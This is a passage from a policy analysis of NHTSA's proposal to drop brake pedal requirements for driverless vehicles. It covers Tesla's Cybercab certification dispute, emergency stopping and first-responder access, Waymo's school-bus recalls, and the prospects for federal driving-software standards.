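Other designs fall outside the list. Robomart has applied for an exemption from parts of Standard No. 500, which covers low-speed vehicles, for a vehicle that runs with no human driver on board. NHTSA has not announced an update to that standard. Unusual seating also complicates crash testing. National Law Review noted in 2025 that crash test dummies are designed for forward-facing seats, and that NHTSA still had to work out how to use them in other arrangements.

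NHTSA's statement is therefore plausible for a fairly ordinary car with its controls removed but less plausible for a less conventional vehicle, so NHTSA was justified in using the word "may".

A company will need an exemption until the last of the rulemakings it depends on is finished. In September NHTSA said it looked forward to finishing the updates "in the coming months". That seems optimistic for the standards it has not yet proposed to amend, given that the nine-word change on gear displays has already taken more than eight months.

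NHTSA wants the tire placard and gear display changes to apply as soon as it publishes the final rule. The windshield exemption would apply to vehicles built at least 180 days after publication.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has the most at stake. Its Cybercab, unveiled in 2024, is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In 2025 Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, said the company would add a steering wheel and pedals if it had to. Observers later saw several test cars with these controls, according to Carscoops.

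On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with dozens of Cybercabs that have no driving controls, as Condon (2026) reports in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. Tesla has no exemption for the cars and instead certified that they meet all applicable federal standards. The Cybercab was not yet on sale to the public that month, according to WardsAuto, but federal law also covers vehicles that a company puts into service itself.

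NHTSA opened an investigation on the day of the launch. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards do not apply to the car. The document describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which does not rule out temporary ones.

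A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for sworn answers. It contains 21 requests. Failure to answer fully and truthfully can bring penalties of up to $139 million, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes several of the requests:

- Tesla must say whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether it relied on such controls when it certified the car.
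- If it did, it must explain how removing them is compatible with the law against making required safety equipment inoperative.
- It must hand over any information suggesting that the car fails a standard, even from tests it considers invalid.
- It must explain in detail how a car with no pedal satisfies the requirement for a foot control.

Tesla has not made its defense public. Its response was due on 30 September, and when it asked for eight more weeks, it got until 30 October. Tesla did respond, but the public version is one sentence saying that the entire file is confidential business information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

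Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car that does all the driving itself. This argument is weak for the brakes. NHTSA rejected a similar reading in its letter to Google, and it would have little reason to propose exempting these vehicles from the foot control requirement if the requirement did not already apply to them.

Tesla might have a better argument if it attached a working pedal, certified the car and then removed the pedal, because it could say that the car complied when it was certified. But a safety standard would mean little if a manufacturer could remove the required part before the first passenger got in. The law on inoperative equipment exists to prevent this. NHTSA's questions do not establish that Tesla used temporary controls.

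Tesla may also expect the rules to change before the dispute is settled. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that Tesla's reading of the standards will hold up or Washington will rewrite them in time. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had told investors that the company had a partner in NHTSA, though he did not want to say they were "in lockstep".

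The brake rule would remove only some of the obstacles. Once it took effect, Tesla could build new Cybercabs without a brake pedal and certify their brakes under the amended standard. The rule presumably would not apply to cars already built, which had to meet the standard in force at the time. It also would not resolve NHTSA's questions about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns. The mirror issue could take longer to resolve because NHTSA has yet to propose its amendment on rear visibility.

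If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption like Zoox's. The interim rule of July 2026 might let NHTSA include the cars Tesla has already built. But the exemption would allow at most 2,500 cars a year, and Axios reports that Elon Musk's strategy depends on producing Cybercabs by the millions.

Tesla could also fall back on Denholm's plan and fit the controls, at least in some cars. Carscoops suggests selling private buyers a version they can drive and keeping the version without controls for fleets. If the controls were removable, the car would plainly fall under the existing rules while they were attached, but NHTSA would have to decide how to treat it when they were in the trunk. Tesla raised a very similar question in the 2022 rulemaking but did not get a change.

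### Zoox and Waymo

The brake rule alone would change little for Zoox in the short term, because the company would still need its exemption and be limited by the annual cap.

The proposal would not benefit the present fleet of Waymo, the largest operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, because those vehicles keep their manual controls and need no exemption. In June 2026 Waymo had thousands of vehicles carrying customers in 11 cities and planned to reach 20 cities by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics. A robotaxi business can therefore grow large under the existing standards. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* implies the same when it notes that many autonomous vehicles comply fully.

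Tesla's older robotaxis are in the same position. Before the Cybercab, the company's service used only conventional Teslas and had been running in Austin for more than a year.

The brake rule could matter to Waymo if it later decides to order a vehicle without controls. It might also affect Waymo's competitive position. Waymo can now add as many vehicles as it can buy and equip, while Zoox cannot. Waymo would lose that advantage if NHTSA completed all the amendments Zoox needs.

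### What the states decide

Federal standards govern how manufacturers build a vehicle. States decide whether and how it may operate on their roads, through registration, licensing and permits. A company whose robotaxi meets every federal standard may still need permits from a state, such as California, before it can carry paying passengers there.

In June 2026, Tesla had driverless cars in three Texas cities, but its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area was not autonomous. California's permit requirements are presumably part of the reason.

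States have less freedom to regulate vehicle design. Where a federal safety standard is in force, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. If the brake amendment becomes final, a state probably could not require a brake pedal in a vehicle without manual controls. It could still refuse to let a company run a robotaxi service, or attach conditions to the permit.

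### Heavy trucks and buses

The brake proposal does not cover heavy vehicles. Even a large passenger shuttle might exceed the weight limit of Standard No. 135. Above that limit, Standard No. 105 covers hydraulic brakes and Standard No. 121 covers air brakes, which most large trucks use. Neither standard is on NHTSA's list of updates.

Several of the other proposals, including those on gear displays and windshields, cover heavy trucks and buses as well as cars. If NHTSA adopted everything it has announced, a company could build a heavy truck with no windshield wipers or gear display, but its brakes would still have to meet standards written for a human driver.

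## What happens in an emergency if nobody can press a brake?

In a robotaxi without a pedal, passengers can ask for a stop but cannot brake the car themselves. Police officers and firefighters depend largely on reaching the company by phone or through a speaker on the car. NHTSA's proposal would not require manufacturers to give either group a substitute for the pedal.

### Why keep a manual brake?

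The main argument for keeping a manual brake comes from AAMVA (2026), the association of motor vehicle administrators, which also represents law enforcement officials. It says manual controls have let first responders handle vehicles safely in emergencies, and it worries most about vehicles that have stopped working. It wants NHTSA to preserve manual braking for passengers and emergency crews, and to give manual controls priority over other ways of braking in an emergency.

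AAMVA also objects to the lack of common rules. A car might have an on-board system that works the brakes and a separate control that passengers can use only to request a stop. If each company decides how the two interact, a passenger or police officer who knows one robotaxi may not know what to do in another. AAMVA wants NHTSA to settle these details before it amends the standard.

The association's members deal with automated vehicles every day, so its opinion deserves some weight. But its comment cites no incidents or figures, so it does not show how often a manual brake would have helped.

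Shaun Kildare, research director of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said in Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) that passengers must have a way to say "I want off of this ride" before regulators take controls away. A stop button could meet that demand, but AAMVA wants a control that works the brakes.

The unions are mostly concerned about people outside the car. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO mentions flaggers, line crews and emergency medical technicians, among others. A pedal would protect them only if someone aboard saw the danger and braked in time. The federation also says automated public transport will always need a human operator on board. A trained operator could use a manual brake sensibly, which would largely answer the objection that passengers might misuse it.

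### Why remove it?

NHTSA argues that a passenger might brake by accident or at the wrong moment. Suppose a passenger stamps on the brake of a robotaxi traveling at 40 mph (64 km/h), with another car one second, or 18 meters (59 feet), behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car covers 27 meters (88 feet) before it begins to slow. Even if it then brakes as hard as the robotaxi, the two collide because the gap was 9 meters too short.

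The driving software can cause the same crash by braking for no reason, but unlike a passenger looking at a phone, it monitors the traffic behind the vehicle.

Only the person in one seat could use a brake pedal. Zoox's vehicle has four seats in two facing rows and drives in either direction, so the front seats on one trip may be the back seats on the next. Some passengers ride backward and cannot easily see the road ahead. Others may be children or people who cannot use their legs, and the vehicle may also be empty.

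These are good reasons not to rely on a pedal, but they only weakly support giving passengers no other emergency control. Every passenger could reach a button beside their seat, and the software could respond to it without stopping abruptly in front of another car.

### The question NHTSA left open

In a footnote that The Drive quotes more fully, NHTSA takes no position on passenger stops. The footnote leaves open what control a passenger would use, which could be a button, an app or a voice command, and how the ADS should respond. The car could brake at once in its lane or keep going until it found a safe place to pull over.

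NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide some means of stopping the car and told Jalopnik that the method "would likely vary by manufacturer". But under the amended brake standard, a company could certify a car with no control that lets passengers stop it.

For now, NHTSA could order a recall if a missing or ineffective stop control created an unreasonable safety risk, but it might not learn of the problem until someone had needed the control. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary technical guidance for developers, including the parts on emergency responders, remote assistance and vehicle behavior after a crash.

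NHTSA could reasonably postpone deciding how a car must respond when a passenger tries to stop it. The right response depends on the traffic and the emergency, so that decision belongs with the rules for driving software. NHTSA has less reason to postpone requiring a stop control. It already proposes a brake warning light that passengers can see from every seat. It could also require a stop control within reach of every seat, marked with a common symbol, and decide later exactly how quickly the car must respond.

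### A moving car with working software

A passenger may need to stop a robotaxi even when its software is working normally. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) gives three examples: a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence between passengers and a hazard outside.

Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes how a stop works in its vehicles:

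1. The passenger presses "Pull Over" on the touchscreen beside the seat, or contacts Zoox's support staff.
2. The staff speak to the passengers through the car's audio system to confirm the request.
3. The car pulls over at the earliest safe opportunity, which may not be right away.
4. The staff help to open the doors.

An emergency button above each row of seats also calls Zoox's staff, who can ask the car to pull over or contact the emergency services. The button does not call 911, and there may be a short delay before the call connects.

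At the 25 mph (40 km/h) limit on some San Francisco streets, the car covers about 11 meters (37 feet) per second. If confirming the request took ten seconds (an invented figure), the car would travel 112 meters (367 feet) before it began to look for a place to stop. A passenger with a pedal that slowed the car at 5 m/s² could stop it in about 12.5 meters (41 feet).

Stopping as fast as possible is better in some emergencies than in others. In a fire, a few seconds could matter a great deal because passengers need to get out immediately. A passenger who feels ill can usually wait until the car has left the traffic lane, and might prefer to continue to a hospital. If one passenger threatens another, the aggressor can use a pedal too, and stopping in the middle of a busy road might leave the victim with nowhere to go.

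A stop button helps least when the hazard is outside the car, because the software may be running normally and still fail to recognize the danger. Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* reports that a Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at an active emergency scene in June 2026. A passenger with a brake pedal could have stopped the car as soon as they saw the smoke. With a pull-over button, the passenger has to rely on the same software to decide when stopping is safe, unless a remote employee steps in.

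Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) describes another way to stop the car. Tesla says it designed the Cybercab to leave autonomous mode and park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or a door opens and stays open. The company describes this as a way for emergency crews to keep the car from moving. A passenger might use it too, but would have to take off the seat belt just before the car braked.

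A passenger who unbuckles in a Zoox gets a reminder, and the company may end the ride if the belt stays off. Unbuckling can therefore have quite different results in two robotaxis, which supports AAMVA's complaint about inconsistency.

### A moving car whose software has failed

A manual brake would be most useful if the ADS stopped responding while the car was moving. A touchscreen button that sends a request to the ADS might then do nothing. A pedal connected hydraulically to the brakes would still work, though the passenger would have to press harder without power assistance.

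Some pedals lack such a connection and instead send an electronic signal to a brake controller, so they work without the ADS but not without electricity. The important feature is the ability to bypass the ADS, which an emergency button wired directly to the brake controller could also provide. The passenger could not steer with either control, so the car might stop in its lane on a straight road but leave the road on a bend.

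A second on-board system that detects a failure and stops the car would often be better than a pedal, because it would not depend on a passenger noticing the problem and would also work in an empty car. The backup brakes in the Virginia Tech tests covered only a fault in the main brake controller, and backup brakes do not help if no computer is working to control them.

Neither Sidley nor Crowell mentions a proposed requirement for a second system that would stop the car if the automated driving system failed. Such a requirement would protect against that failure more directly than a pedal would.

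A pedal might still help if the ADS and its backup both failed and someone alert was sitting within reach. Neither AAMVA nor the union federation estimates how often that might happen, which makes it hard to weigh this benefit against the equally uncertain risk of accidental braking.

### A stopped car that must stay where it is

Before firefighters reach into a robotaxi or work beside it, they need to know that it will not drive away. In a conventional car, they can usually switch off the engine and set the parking brake. The table, based on Tesla's guide and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), shows what they can do with two vehicles that have no pedals.

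| Task | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the company | Phone, or speakers on the doors | Phone, or speakers on the door pillars |
| End autonomous mode | Only Zoox's remote or on-site staff can do it | Ask Tesla, or open a door and keep it open |
| Keep the car from moving if nobody answers | Chock the wheels | Surround the car with obstacles its cameras can see, then chock the wheels |
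| Open a door from outside | Press the door button, or break the glass and pull the emergency handle | Press the button on the pillar, or reach through the window to the inside handle |

The Zoox entry for chocking is inferred from the company's towing instructions, in which crews are to phone Zoox first and then chock the wheels.

The Cybercab gives emergency crews more ways to act on their own, but Tesla still tells them to wait for its confirmation before doing much to the car. As a last resort, they can disable the car by cutting a cable loop under the hood or behind a door pillar. If they also cut the low-voltage battery cable, the speakers stop working, and anyone talking to Tesla through the car has to contact the company another way.

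A brake pedal would help little here because it holds a car only while someone presses it. A parking brake that crews could set by hand would be more useful, if it were strong enough to hold the car against its motor. NHTSA also proposes to make that control optional, although that change has attracted much less attention than the one to the pedal.

Passengers also need to be able to get out. After a crash, a Zoox's powered doors keep working for about five minutes, until the 12-volt batteries drain. After that, passengers can pull an emergency handle and push the door open. The Cybercab's inside handles also have a mechanical release that works without power, but its doors are heavy and do not stay open on their own.

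### A stopped car that must be moved

To clear a disabled robotaxi from a road, crews have to drive, tow or push it. Towing and pushing are easier if the wheels can turn, so the most useful manual control would be one that releases the parking brake, not one that applies the brakes.

A Zoox weighs 2,650 kilograms (5,842 pounds), and even the company's on-site staff cannot release its electronic parking brake. A tow crew first confirms with Zoox that autonomous mode is off, then chocks two wheels and attaches straps. The crew puts a wheel skate, a small wheeled platform, under each tire, removes the chocks and winches the vehicle onto a flatbed truck. Towing it with its wheels on the ground would damage it and might overheat its high-voltage system. If no Zoox employee is there to help, crews may push it with another vehicle's bumper, which could damage the Zoox's sensors.

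This problem is partly a side effect of the mechanical retention requirement, which keeps the wheels locked when a car loses power. Conventional cars with electric parking brakes can have it too, even though they have a brake pedal.

A manual brake release would make towing easier, but anyone could use it, including a vandal on a steep street. Crews would also need a way to slow the car once it began to roll. A brake pedal would help only with this part of the job, and only if someone could also steer.

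Converted robotaxis keep all their controls, so a person can get in and drive one away if the company turns off autonomous mode and the car still works. Adding only a brake pedal to a Zoox would not let a police officer drive it to the curb. Waymo says its cars may stop in the road if that is the safest course, and it sends a roadside team if necessary.

It is not clear how well these arrangements work. The companies' guides give instructions but do not include how long officers wait for an answer or passengers wait for a car to pull over. Zoox's demonstration exemption required it to report stuck vehicles to NHTSA, which should give the agency some data on one fleet.

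NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 about driverless vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out in TTNews (2026) that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency. A firefighter who has to phone a robotaxi company cannot do other work during the call.

### Remote staff and driving licenses

Remote employees can stop a Zoox, open its doors and turn off autonomous mode. If the data connection failed, they could do none of these things, and passengers and crews would have to rely on the emergency handles, wheel chocks and whatever the car did by itself.

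NHTSA's proposal would ban brakes that only a remote signal can activate. On-board software alone could satisfy that rule. AAMVA also wants a control inside the vehicle that lets a person start braking.

AAMVA's call for remote operators to hold driving credentials clearly makes sense for someone who steers or brakes remotely, but less clearly for an employee who only confirms a passenger's request and lets the ADS choose where to stop. NHTSA describes Zoox's "TeleGuidance tacticians" as remote assistants who monitor the vehicles, a role that may include both kinds of work.

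An ordinary license would also be only a minimum qualification, because it shows that someone can drive from inside a car, but not that they can judge a scene through cameras or cope with delayed video. The amended brake standard would not regulate what license remote operators hold, so the states would decide unless NHTSA or Congress acted.

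## Who checks that the software brakes when it should?

No federal agency tests how well a robotaxi drives before it carries passengers. The brake standard covers how a car responds once its software commands a stop, but no federal standard covers whether the software gives that command in time. Checking that is up to the manufacturer, and NHTSA usually looks into it only after something has gone wrong on the road. However, if a vehicle needs an exemption, as Zoox's did, NHTSA reviews the whole vehicle first and can attach conditions.

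### Recalls for bad driving

A car can meet every safety standard and still have a defect. NHTSA can investigate and recall vehicles already on the road under its defect authority, which it applies to driving software as well as mechanical parts.

NHTSA investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they ask the manufacturer for records and look for similar incidents. If the problem seems serious, they move on to an engineering analysis of its scope and severity. Manufacturers usually announce a recall before NHTSA orders one. For a robotaxi, the remedy is normally a software update. If the problem continues after the recall, investigators can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked.

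### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm because children may be crossing the road. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo after media reports that one of its robotaxis in Georgia had driven around such a bus. The investigation covered an estimated 2,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

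The problem was larger in Austin, Texas, where officials documented 19 illegal passings of school buses and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service because it believed its latest software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

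Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software by 17 November. The Austin school district said that the violations continued after the update, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, is investigating further incidents from January 2026. One involved a bus on a special-needs route.

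NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was supposedly complete.

This is good evidence that the update did not solve the problem, but the update may still have helped. The period after it was probably much longer than the period before, and Waymo's fleet was growing, so most of the incidents could fall after the update even if each car made the mistake less often. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

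Waymo reported no collisions, but NHTSA acted without waiting for a child to be hurt. The recall came 54 days after the agency opened its investigation. But 331 days after the recall, the agency was still checking whether the remedy worked, and the cars had stayed in service.

Waymo has had similar trouble with closed roads. By July 2026, it had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering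 its robotaxis*.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the freeway problem. California could act quickly because it controls the permits, but NHTSA has no permit to withdraw from a converted car that meets the federal standards.

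### Crash reports and guidance

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, under a Standing General Order it issued as an enforcement tool. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them.

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. The agency says its contact with companies about such reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. One investigation began on 28 January 2026 after a report that a Waymo had struck and injured a child, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the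 area of a school* (2026).

Crash reports miss many braking failures, because a car can fail to stop without hitting anything. NHTSA heard about the school bus case, for example, from the media. The crash reporting order did not require Waymo to report it, because the car passed the bus without a collision. In 2025 NHTSA also removed some types of crash from the order because they seldom led to any follow-up. That change saves work for the agency and the companies, but it doesn't help NHTSA learn about near misses.

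NHTSA also gives developers voluntary guidance. It has begun drafting what it calls the first major update since 2017, with help from industry and safety experts. A company that ignores the guidance might find its choices harder to defend in a defect investigation.

### The letter of 8 July 2026

Thirteen days after announcing the brake proposal, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "recent, disturbing trend". In the letter, NHTSA (2026) said it had found a clear pattern of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others did not respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

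Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that is unsafe even though nothing in it has broken. He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". He pointed out that a human driver who obstructs a rescue can face a fine or jail.

Morrison told the companies to focus on the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He threatened to use the agency's enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that he specified no penalties. The letter is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it contains no count of incidents and names no company, but it shows that NHTSA considers the driving of some vehicles now on the road unacceptable.

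### AV STEP and its withdrawal

NHTSA had planned a voluntary program, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), that would have offered companies something in return for more information. NHTSA (2025) published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, though Crowell dates it to January 2026.

A company that joined the program would have had to submit independent assessments of its safety processes. It would also have reported to NHTSA every quarter, after certain incidents, and whenever its operations changed. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, the reports would have included traffic violations, and NHTSA would have published information about each participant. In exchange, a company whose vehicles did not meet the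 federal standards could have obtained an exemption.

AV STEP was also open to companies whose vehicles already met the standards, but those companies had much less to gain from joining. If Waymo had joined, it might have had to report the school bus incidents itself.

NHTSA announced on 25 June 2026, the same day as the brake proposal, that it was withdrawing AV STEP. It had wanted the program to oversee a large share of automated driving, but the comments suggested that few companies would take part. Crowell quotes a warning from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably "outweigh the benefit of program participation". Commenters also disagreed about the role of the independent assessors and how the program would fit with state rules. NHTSA said it was already meeting the program's goals in other ways,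 such as faster exemptions and simpler crash reporting.

None of these reasons concerns brakes, but the two decisions are consistent. Exemptions were AV STEP's main incentive, and they will be less useful once NHTSA has updated the standards.

NHTSA was probably right that a voluntary program with few members would have achieved little. But if companies will not report voluntarily, the same comments could also support requiring them to, and the National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety group, asked NHTSA to make the program mandatory. Faster exemptions and simpler crash reports do not provide the information on traffic violations that AV STEP would have collected.

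### A driving test for software

NHTSA's planned rulemaking on assessing the performance of automated driving systems, number 2127-AM99 on the federal agenda, is still at the pre-rule stage but could eventually lead to the first federal driving test for software. The agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice asking the public how to assess driving, but NHTSA had apparently not published it by early December.

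The agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things an automated driving system must be able to do, and to write a test for each. It also wants metrics that predict and track safety. The result would be one or more new federal safety standards, and manufacturers would have to certify compliance with them.

The agency made an earlier attempt in December 2020, when it asked for comments on a *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that there was not yet enough road data to show whether a new standard was needed. That was a fair point then, but it is much weaker now that companies run thousands of robotaxis.

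Like any safety standard, these would have to be objective. Morrison told Bloomberg News, in an interview that Transport Topics republished, that the goal was for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A stopping test can provide that certainty because it consists of one command and one measured distance, but a test of driving is harder to write.

Good driving depends on reliability. A car passes the brake standard's cold test if the best of its six stops with each load is short enough. That is a sensible way to find out what brakes can do, but it would be a poor test of driving software, because a robotaxi that stopped for only one school bus in six would be unacceptable.

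Rare failures are also hard to find on a test track. If software fails in a fraction p of its encounters with school buses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent test runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 encounters (an invented figure). Ten test runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, and it would take about 3,000 runs to raise that to 95%. Yet a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass one a week on average.

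A company can also tune its software to a published test. NHTSA could prevent this by varying the position of the bus, the light or the traffic, but then two laboratories might get different results for the same car, and the test would no longer be objective.

Under the 1972 ruling on crash test dummies, every laboratory would also need the same test equipment. To test whether a car obeys police hand signals, NHTSA might have to specify a dummy officer, its uniform and every movement of its arms.

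A shuttle that drives at 25 mph (40 km/h) on a few dry streets needs different skills from a robotaxi on a freeway, so a single set of tests would not suit both. Companies also update their software often, and an update could change how a car drives after it has passed the tests.

NHTSA could still write a basic test for a stopped school bus, which would catch software that could not handle the situation at all. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research on simulation and on augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to the real ones around a test car. Both could make it practical to run many more variations of a scene. The agency is also studying independent recorders that would document what happened around a vehicle, so that investigators could compare this with the software's record.

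Other countries rely more on judgment. On 24 June 2026, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. The draft on which NHTSA sought comments in January would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, monitor its vehicles after deployment, and have a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. This approach can cover situations that no track test includes, but someone has to decide whether the argument is convincing. That is hard to reconcile with US standards, because manufacturers must be able to certify their own compliance.

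Morrison hopes NHTSA will finish the driving standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubts it will, because even a proposed rule is far off. NHTSA's record supports that doubt, since the agency took seven years to get from an advance notice to a proposal on brakes, a much simpler subject.

### Which should come first?

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, wants NHTSA to withdraw the brake proposal. It says enforceable standards must come before deployment, and argues that NHTSA has a duty to set minimum requirements and should not adjust old standards to accommodate "untested autonomous technologies". Its best evidence is NHTSA's July letter, which it quotes at length.

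The unions stand to gain from keeping human operators and the companies from replacing them, but the unions' argument about timing does not depend on who benefits. If NHTSA finishes updating the old standards in 2027 or 2028, and the driving standards do not exist until 2029 or later, many vehicles without controls will operate in the meantime without the oversight that exemptions now provide.

The unions could also argue that NHTSA would lose bargaining power by issuing the proposed brake rule first. Manufacturers want the rule, and once they have it, they will have less reason to help with a difficult standard for driving. The industry's response to AV STEP suggests that companies do not accept new reporting duties when they expect little in return.

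NHTSA says in its press release on the proposal that brake hardware and driving skill are separate matters and that it is working on both. The same division has long applied to human drivers. The brake standard has never covered whether they brake in time, and the states examine them before licensing them.

The Waymo cases support NHTSA on this point. All the cars in that fleet have brake pedals, and the pedals did not stop them from passing school buses or entering closed lanes. Withdrawing the brake proposal would not improve their software, and companies could still put it in any number of converted cars.

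Delay could also lead to more injuries if it slows the spread of cars that are safer than human drivers. Waymo says its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. But the figure is the company's own and comes from cars with pedals. It is evidence for Waymo's software, but little evidence about other companies' software or the need to remove the pedal.

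The same cases show why the unions worry about relying on recalls. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a recall, and they were still entering closed freeway lanes months after a recall over construction zones. A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet at once. Zoox's exemption limits that risk to 2,500 new vehicles a year, but the brake rule has no such limit.

Advance review would not catch everything either. NHTSA approved Zoox's exemption in the same month that the company recalled its entire fleet over heavy smoke. Keeping the present brake standard also might not keep vehicles without pedals off the road until a framework was ready, since Tesla put its Cybercab into service without an exemption.

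On balance, the evidence justifies closing the gap in reporting before adopting the brake rule, but not delaying the rule until there is a complete set of driving standards, since the pedal requirement does not make the software safer. Requirements to report mileage and serious traffic violations would not depend on a test track, a dummy police officer or agreement on what good driving is. NHTSA is already drafting a rule to make its crash reporting order permanent, and it could propose both requirements there.
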